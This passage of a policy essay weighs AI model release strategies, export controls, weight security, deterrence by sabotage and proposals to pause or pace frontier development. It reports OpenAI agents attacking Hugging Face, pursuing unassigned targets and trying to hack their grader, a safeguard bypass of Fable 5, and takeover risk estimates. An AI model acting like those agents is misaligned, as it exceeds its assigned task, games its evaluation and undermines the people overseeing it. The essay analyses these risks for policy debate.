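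Defenders may lose good tools too. After OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing the real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they ran themselves, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. This is a single case, and it concerns safeguards rather than a model kept from the public, but either restriction leaves a defender who urgently needs help in much the same position.

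Advocates of open-weight models make several of these arguments. Meta made a largely commercial case for its Llama models, saying that businesses could adapt them, keep private data on their own machines, avoid depending on one supplier and pay less. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, argued after the Mythos announcement that restricting open models could leave countries less prepared for cyberattacks. It noted that people had also thought open models extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights in 2019 and when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that those fears had passed both times.

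Those false alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they concerned much weaker models. A company that sells access can cut off a customer or repair a safeguard, but nobody can undo an open release. For a model that really could help a terrorist make a pathogen, that seems to matter more than lower costs or freedom from a supplier.

### Who waits longest?

Withholding a model helps only if it delays the people who would misuse it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence agencies and organised criminals, can get a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a model or using one released abroad. Ordinary defenders, such as small companies and volunteers who maintain free software, may have fewer ways to get one. Opportunists mostly use whatever is easily available.

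If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, it waits 1/λ years on average. The chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), which is also how much an immediate release would add to its chance of having the ability by then. Commey's example rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give these results after one year:

| Group | Average wait if the developer withholds the model | Chance of having a substitute after a year | What release would add |
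|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Ordinary defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunists | Very long | Close to 0% | Nearly 100 points |

At these rates, withholding the model delays defenders more than it delays the attackers who worry governments most. But opportunists gain the most from release, so it could still do more harm than good. Release could also be harmful on balance if the ability is much more useful for attack than for defence.

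Commey then compares four policies, using a formula that adds up benefits and harms over time. With the example values, the best policy is to give selected defenders early access and release the weights later. Immediate open release with safeguards is a close second, continued control is a distant third, and open release with hardly any safeguards is last. Safeguards help because, although sophisticated attackers can remove them, many opportunists won't bother or won't know how.

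The ranking changes a lot with the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open release with safeguards did best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, continued control in 18%, and open release with few safeguards in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Continued control did best in 32% of combinations with wider ranges and 8% with narrower ones. It did well when opportunists would cause a lot of harm and sophisticated attackers were slow to find a substitute.

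So the analysis is more useful for showing what a developer needs to find out than for choosing a policy. It also treats ordinary paid access and very restricted access as one policy, so it can't show whether selling a well-guarded model widely would be better than locking it away or publishing its weights. And it starts after the developer has built the model, so it leaves out the race and any time that a longer lead would give safety researchers.

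Early access does most good if defenders repair their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and the exclusive period lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the attackers' rate. In Commey's main example, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5), and a year of exclusive access gives them a 70% chance. If they need two years and attackers need only three months, the chance falls to 11%, and extending the exclusive period indefinitely would barely improve it.

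### What withholding Mythos achieved

The restricted release of Claude Mythos, which began on 7 April 2026, was something like early access for defenders. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards, to the public on 9 June, so selected defenders had a 63-day head start over Anthropic's ordinary customers.

Competitors needed less time than that. Britain's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos at cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company, although the simulated network had no active defences. The programmer Willison (2026) noted on 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. The security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at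 Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that a smaller and cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user.

At Commey's example rates, defenders would have a 33% chance of finishing first with 63 days of exclusive access and a 14% chance with 23 days. Their real chances were probably better than 14%, because GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards and AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos that did better than the first. That version was the only model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. Attackers who wanted an open-weight model had to wait even longer, since even Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking.

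Anthropic said in May that its first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Mozilla had already repaired 271 in the Firefox browser. But repairs are much slower than discovery. The security researcher Patrick Garrity found that by September developers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws Mythos had discovered, though this count probably leaves out some of the partners' repairs to their own software. Defenders will lose much of the benefit of early access if attackers get a comparable model before developers fix the remaining flaws.

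Withholding Mythos therefore seems to have given a few well-resourced companies a useful head start of several weeks. It didn't keep the ability scarce for long, and couldn't have unless OpenAI had held back too. AISI thinks skill at cyberattacks increasingly comes with general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, any company that improves its models will probably reach the same level, whether or not it is trying to.

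### When the government locked the door

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for trusted partners. Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that the order covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it couldn't check customers' nationality quickly enough, so even government users in allied countries lost them without warning.

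According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), much weaker models could do the same things. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, and GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could write the attack code. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the government restricted Fable for an ability that foreigners could get elsewhere. The order gave Anthropic a reason to train a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day, after 19 days offline.

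The order's legal argument may matter more than the 19 days. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department broke with its long-standing position by treating online access to a model as an export, and applied the rule to all foreigners worldwide rather than only to countries such as China and Russia. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent process.

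The American government asked OpenAI to restrict its next model before launch, but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request to a company. On 26 June, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and it released the model broadly on 9 July. In a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI complained that this kind of process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others.

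A delay of two or three weeks can give officials time to test a model and developers time to repair a safeguard. But it does little to slow AI research, because the developers could still use the models internally. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access at first, but the government exempted them for Mythos 5 after two weeks. Such restrictions can even widen the gap between what a company can use and what everyone else can.

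### Release it before it builds the next one

That gap worries Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI. Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to train its successor. AdamYedidia (2026) reports in *Dwarkesh on public model release* that Patel supports this but wants the wait, perhaps 60 days, to start only when the developer releases the model to the public. If a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let customers use a model, Patel argues, it certainly shouldn't let that model build a more powerful one. Misuse by customers could be serious, but losing control of recursive self-improvement could be much worse.

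Patel also thinks companies will otherwise release less and less, because new models could become unpopular as they replace more workers, and because customers' payments will seem unimportant next to the value of reaching superintelligence first. Patel cites a leaked letter in which Aschenbrenner's investment fund estimates that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. The fund also estimates that training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude take up more than 70% of Anthropic's compute.

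The rule would let outsiders see what a company is about to use in its research, and would make it harder for a few people to keep a much better model to themselves. Developers could still protect their weights from theft, since the rule wouldn't require them to publish the weights. But rivals would have more chance to distil the model. At the rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba this summer, a single company could collect about 96 million exchanges in 60 days. A developer that had stopped building successors could avoid being distilled this way, since the rule wouldn't require it to release anything.

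AdamYedidia finds the proposal convincing overall but doubts that a period of public use without incident would be strong evidence that a model is safe for self-improvement. That doubt seems right, because customers mostly ask for ordinary work and might never see how the model behaves when it controls thousands of experiments. They also use it under safeguards that a company may remove for its own researchers. Public release would probably be better at exposing dangerous models than at proving that the others are safe.

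### Would a rival attack a well-guarded project?

Hendrycks and colleagues think that secrecy and a large lead could also provoke an attack. A country about to build superintelligence endangers its rivals because it could use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals may therefore prefer to sabotage the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. Each country doesn't try to dominate the others because it expects them to sabotage the attempt.

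They describe a series of escalating attacks. A country would start by spying, then secretly sabotage training or make chips fail more often. Next it could openly attack data centres or their power stations, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles. The last step is a wider conflict. Secret sabotage might be hard to notice because training runs often go wrong anyway. Defending against all this would be very difficult. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and spies could still get in.

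Hendrycks and colleagues say this standoff already exists by default, but that it will stay stable only under certain conditions:

- Each side has to know what the other would regard as a reason to attack, and believe that it would act.
- Each side has to see enough of the other's work to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service. Inspections could help with this.
- Data centres have to remain vulnerable, so governments should agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.
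- Large numbers of chips have to stay out of the hands of terrorists and reckless governments.

They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

It is doubtful whether countries can meet these conditions. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but a bid for AI dominance may begin with a new training method that satellites can't detect. A government could start a needless war if it attacks on weak evidence, but it may act too late if it waits for certainty. MAIM also requires a country to strike first at a nuclear-armed rival, rather than retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence, so the rival may not believe the threat.

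Sabotage may not achieve much either. A developer can restart a training run from a saved copy and move a finished model to other data centres. The threat of sabotage may also encourage developers to hide their work, spread it over more sites or finish sooner. The known spying on AI companies in 2026 aimed to obtain their technology rather than break it, and American companies still talk openly about automating their research. If MAIM is already the default, it doesn't seem to be deterring those companies yet.

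Even so, rivals may become more willing to attack as AI gets closer to deciding the balance of power. Aschenbrenner also expected this, writing that countries would have a big incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before that enemy pulled permanently ahead. He wanted to offer China a deal partly to avoid a desperate attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think a strategy very close to his would provoke such an attack.

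Security affects the danger in two ways. A rival that could have copied the model now expects to be left behind, so it has more to fear from the project. It also finds quiet sabotage harder, which leaves louder methods. Suppose it would lose 100 if the project succeeded, and thinks there is a chance *p* of that. An attack that works with probability *k* and costs *C*, including any retaliation, gains it 100*pk* − *C* on average. Let quiet sabotage cost 5 and work half the time against a poorly guarded project, but only a tenth of the time against a well-guarded one. Let a missile strike cost 60 and work 80% of the time against either:

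| Project | *p* | Gain from quiet sabotage | Gain from a missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly guarded | 20% | 5 | −44 |
| Well guarded and racing | 80% | 3 | 4 |
| Well guarded and visibly slowing down | 20% | −3 | −44 |

The numbers are invented, and if war were assumed to be more damaging, the missile strike would never be worthwhile. But the example shows how better security could lead a rival to use military force instead of sabotage if the leader keeps racing. It also shows why a guarded project that slows down might be the safest of the three, since its rival has less to fear and no easy way to interfere.

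But the rival has to know about the slowdown. An isolated network and shielded buildings would stop its spies from taking the weights, but also from seeing that research had slowed. A developer with the best security would need another way to show that it had slowed down.

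## Should a company pause before its models are secure?

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's non-profit board and its safety committee in September 2026, told Patel two months later that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he stressed he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board, and admitted that his view isn't widely held.

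### Christiano's argument

1. AI may soon do AI research without people, and then improve very quickly.
2. At some point during this acceleration, developers would quite likely lose the ability to control the systems they were building.
3. They would therefore need to slow down, or hold back a system they had already built.
4. They could afford to do that only if nobody else had the system or knew how to build it.
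5. Security at AI companies is too weak to stop a state from stealing either.
6. So companies should stop improving their methods now, and start again once they can protect them.

The first step is recursive self-improvement. Christiano wrote in September that within six months of AI taking over all AI research, the field's methods could advance more than they have since the transformer appeared in 2017. He called the evidence very uncertain and thought full automation could be several months to several years away. The second step follows partly from reinforcement learning, since an agent might learn to seek power or hide what it has done if that tends to earn reward.

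Christiano sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that time closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions. In September he had estimated 4% for the next year and 15% for the next three. Constantin reports that Christiano changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

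Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sums up the message as a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can. This fits the other figures. A third of a half is about 17%, significantly more than 10%, and the rest of the danger would come after the first year. Mowshowitz adds that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

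Christiano cites recent break-ins as evidence for the fifth step. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had got into both OpenAI and Anthropic and reached Slack, a workplace messaging service, or OpenAI's shared code. He thinks they could have taken most of the algorithmic work. He may be overstating their access, given what OpenAI says about its separate repositories. But the argument doesn't depend on exactly how much these intruders could have taken, because a state would have far more skill and patience.

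Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a stolen automated researcher would erase the companies' lead just when they needed to use it for safety work. That would undermine their stated reason for racing, which is that they have to stay ahead of China.

The condition for ending the pause also matters. Mowshowitz describes it as lasting until both security and alignment are ready, while Patel and Constantin mention only security. Christiano thinks no single current approach to alignment has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence, so a pause that waited for alignment could last for years.

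### How much security would a pause buy?

Christiano expects the security work to take at least several months, and possibly six to twelve. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a year would be enough to reach SL3 but not SL4 or SL5. So after a year's pause, companies might be safe from intruders like Hacktron but not from Chinese intelligence. They would then have to extend the pause or resume research while much of the danger remained.

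A pause could speed up the security work, though. Engineers could rebuild the company's networks without interrupting experiments, and the company could move programmers, chips and AI agents to security. Managers would also have a strong reason to finish, since research couldn't resume until they did.

A pause mainly protects methods that nobody has invented yet, and only if researchers accept stricter rules when they resume work. It does less to protect methods already in use, which a thief may have copied. Protecting future methods may be enough for Christiano's purpose, because the methods he worries about most are those that would produce superintelligence, and companies presumably don't have all of those yet.

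### Would followers catch up?

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks, because only a company with a lead can afford costly precautions. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

He is right about a company that stops alone. Its nearest American competitor is about two months behind, so a company that paused for six to twelve months would end up four to ten months behind. The competitor's new methods would be just as easy to steal. Christiano's plan therefore needs the leading American companies to stop together. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but Google would have to join as well.

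American companies also have more compute than their Chinese rivals. Christiano wants them to stop improving algorithms, but they could keep building data centres in the meantime. Suppose an American company and a Chinese rival start with equally good algorithms, and the American company has 3.5 times the compute. If the rival's algorithms keep doubling in efficiency every eight months, roughly the historical rate, the rival will make up for having less compute after 8 × log₂ 3.5 months, or about 14. So the American company could stop improving its algorithms for a year and still be able to train a slightly better model. If AI has sped up research so much that efficiency doubles every four months, the rival will catch up in only about seven months.

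To use this advantage, the American company would have to train larger models with its old methods, which could produce a dangerous system. It might do better to keep the chips in reserve unless the rival came close.

### Could security work go on beside research?

A company could also improve its security while continuing its research. Security and research mostly involve different people, and the company would keep its lead. But it would risk building a dangerous system before its defences are ready.

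Forecasters disagree about the odds. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Ege Erdil, who sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts it above 50%. If we assume a constant risk over time, the chance that the dangerous system arrives before the defences is:

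| Forecast | Defences take 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: 33% within a year | 18% | 33% | 56% |
| Kokotajlo: at least 50% before 2029 | At least 15% | At least 28% | At least 49% |
| Erdil: 20% before 2029 | 5% | 10% | 19% |

The three aren't forecasting exactly the same thing, and the figures for the first months are too high if the risk grows over time. But even on Erdil's forecast, a company that needed two years to keep out a state would have nearly a one in five chance of building the system before then. Decker, who sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, would find a pause now much harder to justify.

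A company could compromise by continuing until its models approach some threshold, then stopping if its defences aren't ready. This would avoid a needless delay if progress is slow. The compromise requires both the ability to evaluate risk and the ability to restrain development, which Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Christiano doubts that companies evaluate risk well enough to notice in time when things start to go wrong. Companies would also have to stop just as their models became most useful to them, and the methods they had found along the way could leak before they reached the threshold.

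### If the thief has fewer chips

The argument is weaker if the thief is short of chips. Return to the example of automated researchers that let the leader work three times as fast as today, and suppose a rival steals both them and the methods. By the square-root rule, a rival with *r* times fewer chips could do research at 3/√*r* times today's speed. The leader could slow to 1/√*r* of its full speed without falling behind:

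| Leader's advantage in chips | Rival's speed after the theft | Slowest the leader can go and stay level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times (Chinese companies pool their chips) | 2.7 times today's | 91% of full speed |
| 3.5 times (one company against another) | 1.6 times today's | 53% of full speed |
| 9 times (the whole United States against all of China) | Today's speed | 33% of full speed |

In the middle row, the leader can cut its speed by almost half, but it still has to go 1.6 times as fast as today. People who already think today's pace is too fast are unlikely to consider that slowing down. In the last row, the leader can return to today's speed, but only if American companies pool their chips. If the leader stops completely, the rival eventually overtakes it in every row.

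So a chip shortage makes theft less disastrous, but Christiano's conclusion still holds unless the shortage gets much worse. A rival that also feared losing control of the stolen system might hold back too, but the leader would be unwise to rely on that.

### Pausing now or later

Some people would rather pause later. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might accelerate, prefers an international pause in two years to one now. He thinks a pause could plausibly do ten times as much good once AI can help solve the problems it is meant to address. A company that pauses early also gives up part of the lead it may need at the most dangerous moment, and may find it harder to win support for a second pause. Another objection, from the debate Patel hosted, is that if developers pause now, people still won't understand what is at stake.

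Christiano's argument is a reason to use some of the lead early anyway, because a later pause achieves little if a theft cuts it short. Suppose the American companies are six months ahead, and a month of pausing later is worth ten times a month of pausing now. If they wait, and have a 30% chance of avoiding a theft during the later pause, its expected value is 0.3 × 6 × 10, or 18. If they use half the lead now to improve security, and this raises the chance to 90%, they get 3 + 0.9 × 3 × 10, or 30. The two choices would be equally good if the companies already had a 50% chance of avoiding a theft, which would be an optimistic estimate with current security.

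### The dispute over stopping alone

Two weeks before Christiano's interview, the blogger Scott Alexander's post *Against SURA* started an argument among AI safety writers about whether a company should stop even if nobody joins it. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition of the view, which holds that companies that take the danger seriously must stop regardless of what their competitors do, that their employees should resign even if they work on alignment, and that a country should restrict AI even if it expects others to keep racing.

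Alexander would most like a pause that all companies and governments join, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it will probably fail, so humanity's survival may well depend on Plan C, in which the most careful companies stay ahead and use their lead for safety. If those companies stop and their best people resign, Plan C gets worse. Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may fail and considers this Alexander's best point. But he thinks moderate versions of SURA would probably help even under Plan C, and that people who resign in protest do raise awareness.

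Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Plan C is equivalent to an openly nationalist race. In both, people who believe they are the good side rush to build a dangerous system before anyone worse can. Alexander replies (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*) that his second choice is a pause among the most careful companies. If that fails too, he doesn't think the better side should surrender, just as he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil. Pace instead compares the careful company to a militia that plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards.

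The analogies differ mainly in how good it would be for the better side to win. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40% if the careful company leads, 60% if a careless one does, and 10% if everyone pauses. Stopping alone then makes sense only if it has more than a 40% chance of leading to a joint pause. If the chance of disaster with the careful company leading were 55% instead, the chance of a joint pause would only have to be more than 10%.

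Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped capability research. It might stop only its frontier training runs, or small experiments as well. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and works with other companies and countries to improve its definition of a pause. If the others don't pause, it resumes training.

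A company that paused could keep selling its existing models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a mutual pause similarly argues that a halt to training needn't take away the chatbots people already use.

A failed attempt would do much less harm under this plan. Suppose it loses the company some of its lead and raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 43%. With the other numbers as before, the attempt is worthwhile if it has more than about a 9% chance of bringing about a joint pause. For a company that never resumes, that threshold is 40%.

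Christiano's pause also has a defined end. It would help with Alexander's Plan C, because a careful company can't use its lead for safety if somebody steals its model. Someone who rejects SURA could therefore support Christiano's proposal, at least if several leading companies took part.

### Why a conditional promise may be harder to keep

Irving thinks it isn't necessarily easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to get it to pause unconditionally, even though the promise requires nothing until the others act. Managers can carry out an unconditional pause by canceling training runs and giving people other work. If the pause is conditional, they also have to decide whether competitors have really stopped, using ambiguous evidence and guesses about how those competitors will respond. Companies don't usually act on evidence like that.

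For example, suppose managers think there is a 30% chance that a competitor has paused, and then receive a report that it has. If such reports are right 80% of the time, the managers should now be about 63% sure. A company that wanted to be 90% sure would carry on, even if the competitor had stopped. The competitor might then see no response and start again. If both companies had made the same promise, each could wait for the other to pause first without breaking it.

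A plain pause is also easier to define, because a company can describe it in terms of its own teams and projects, whereas a shared definition has to suit companies that organise their research differently. A company can also act quickly on its own. In late September, OpenAI halted training of its latest models hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents involving its agents, according to Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026), which relays the Associated Press.

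Irving's own plan doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the company has to judge what its competitors are doing before it decides whether to resume. But the company will already have paused by then, so competitors have something to respond to. It could also set the date of that decision in advance, which would limit how much of its lead it could lose.

### What the companies have promised

No leading company has promised to stop improving its methods until it can protect them from theft by a state. OpenAI has slowed down twice, but both pauses were responses to misbehaving agents, and protecting its methods from theft was not the condition for resuming. *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (TechSpot, 2026) describes the first pause, in August, which followed its models' attack on Hugging Face. By September, OpenAI was asking for a wider slowdown, according to *OpenAI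 is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026).

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026, in version 3 of the policy, which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

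Its main reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic also argued that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as RAND's SL5. The first reason is a good argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker argument against the kind of short pause Irving proposes. The second supports Christiano's case at least as well as Anthropic's, because a company that can't protect a model from a state without the government's help could get that help before it builds the model.

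On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The criticism of Anthropic's change is fair, since a promise to pause is most useful when competition makes it hard to keep. But Anthropic's competitors have also left themselves room to relax their precautions if others do.

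In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a more detailed critic, infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and only then pause and use its lead to work on alignment. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which would leave time for little of the security work that Christiano thinks may take six to twelve months.

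## What slowdown could companies and governments agree on?

Since September, the heads of several leading AI companies have said they want to slow down together. Dario Amodei's plan is the most detailed, and he gives two reasons for it. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build the next generation of AI. His other reason is the breach of Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

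### Three steps and five principles

The September essay proposes three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take in strict order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
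3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In November, Amodei described the third step more specifically, saying the US should coordinate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

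Amodei wants this law to be a minimum that American states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points. He adds that Amodei's requests on China amount to three bills: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The Chip Security bill would require exporters of advanced chips to build in a way to check where the chips are.

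None of the five elements is specifically a rule against theft, though auditors could also examine a company's security. This seems a serious gap, since a leak from one company could erase the lead that lets companies slow down together without falling behind.

### Fourteen days

Anthropic has started with a small version of the speed limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed its next model by six weeks, until January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

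Two weeks may sound trivial, but the effect depends on how quickly a company builds each new model. Suppose it makes no progress on the successor during the wait:

| Time to build a successor | Time including the wait | Share of former speed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 104 days | 87% |
| 30 days | 44 days | 68% |
| 14 days | 28 days | 50% |
| 3 days | 17 days | 18% |

A company that observed the wait could go through at most 26 generations in a year. That limit would hardly matter at a normal pace of development, but it would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

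A 90-day wait per model would still set a company back about seven weeks a year. With the six-week delay, the total is about three months, which is longer than a leading American company's lead of roughly two months over its nearest competitor. Anthropic can probably withstand one such year, but it would find the policy hard to keep up if nobody else adopted it. That is presumably why Amodei wants Congress to impose a speed limit on everyone.

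A thief would not observe the wait either. Someone who stole the model on its first day could use it for AI research almost two weeks before its owner did. The owner's disadvantage would be small with a 14-day wait but large if the wait grew to several months, so a longer wait would need better security.

### Who supports it

On 12 September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies are among Anthropic's main competitors, both backed the call to slow down (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, names Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the prominent leaders who have publicly supported the ability to slow down. That is less specific than backing the call, because someone can want the ability without wanting to use it yet.

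Jensen Huang criticized Amodei's approach well before the essay. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that people who want to develop a technology safely should do it in the open. Huang's company sells the chips that a slowdown might leave idle, but the argument for openness doesn't depend on that. Openness conflicts with containment, however, because if everyone can inspect a model, everyone can usually copy or distil it.

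Other critics distrust Anthropic as an advocate for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition encourages carelessness, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and objects to letting the industry police itself. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told *Scientific American* that he didn't think an earlier Anthropic proposal for a global slowdown was genuine, and that he expected Amodei to keep going at full speed.

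Karpf is right that a slowdown tends to suit whoever is ahead when it begins. If every company goes at half speed, their order stays the same. Altman and Musk supported the idea anyway, which is some evidence that they take the danger seriously, though supporting an idea commits them to little until somebody writes down the terms. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that putting the agreement into practice is harder.

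Progress since then has mostly been on the first step. Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access in October, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. On 29 September six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Amodei welcomes it as support for steps like his own. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, which is close to the opposite of a slowdown. Audits could eventually make a slowdown easier to check, but none of the accord's signatories agreed to slow down.

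### Why competitors can't just shake hands on it

Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. In the United States, the main difficulty is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are harshest on competitors who agree to fix prices or limit output. If carmakers agreed to build fewer cars, a court would rule the agreement illegal without asking whether it did any good. An agreement between AI companies to train fewer or weaker models looks similar.

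Companies that agree to slow down for safety reasons may still violate antitrust law. An association of engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that a private group can't defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Agreeing to slow research is also legally risky. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control technology, and they settled the case.

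Companies that lose such a case may owe customers or competitors three times the damage. They have several ways to reduce the risk:

- Each company can decide alone to slow down and publicly invite others to follow, as Anthropic has done. This is legal if there is no agreement behind it, but it gives none of them a commitment to rely on.
- They can lobby together for a law that slows all of them, since antitrust law protects joint petitions to the government.
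- They can ask the Justice Department for a letter stating that it doesn't intend to challenge their plan. The letter wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing.
- Congress can grant an exemption. The Defense Production Act already offers a defence to companies that make voluntary agreements under government supervision, and the government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.

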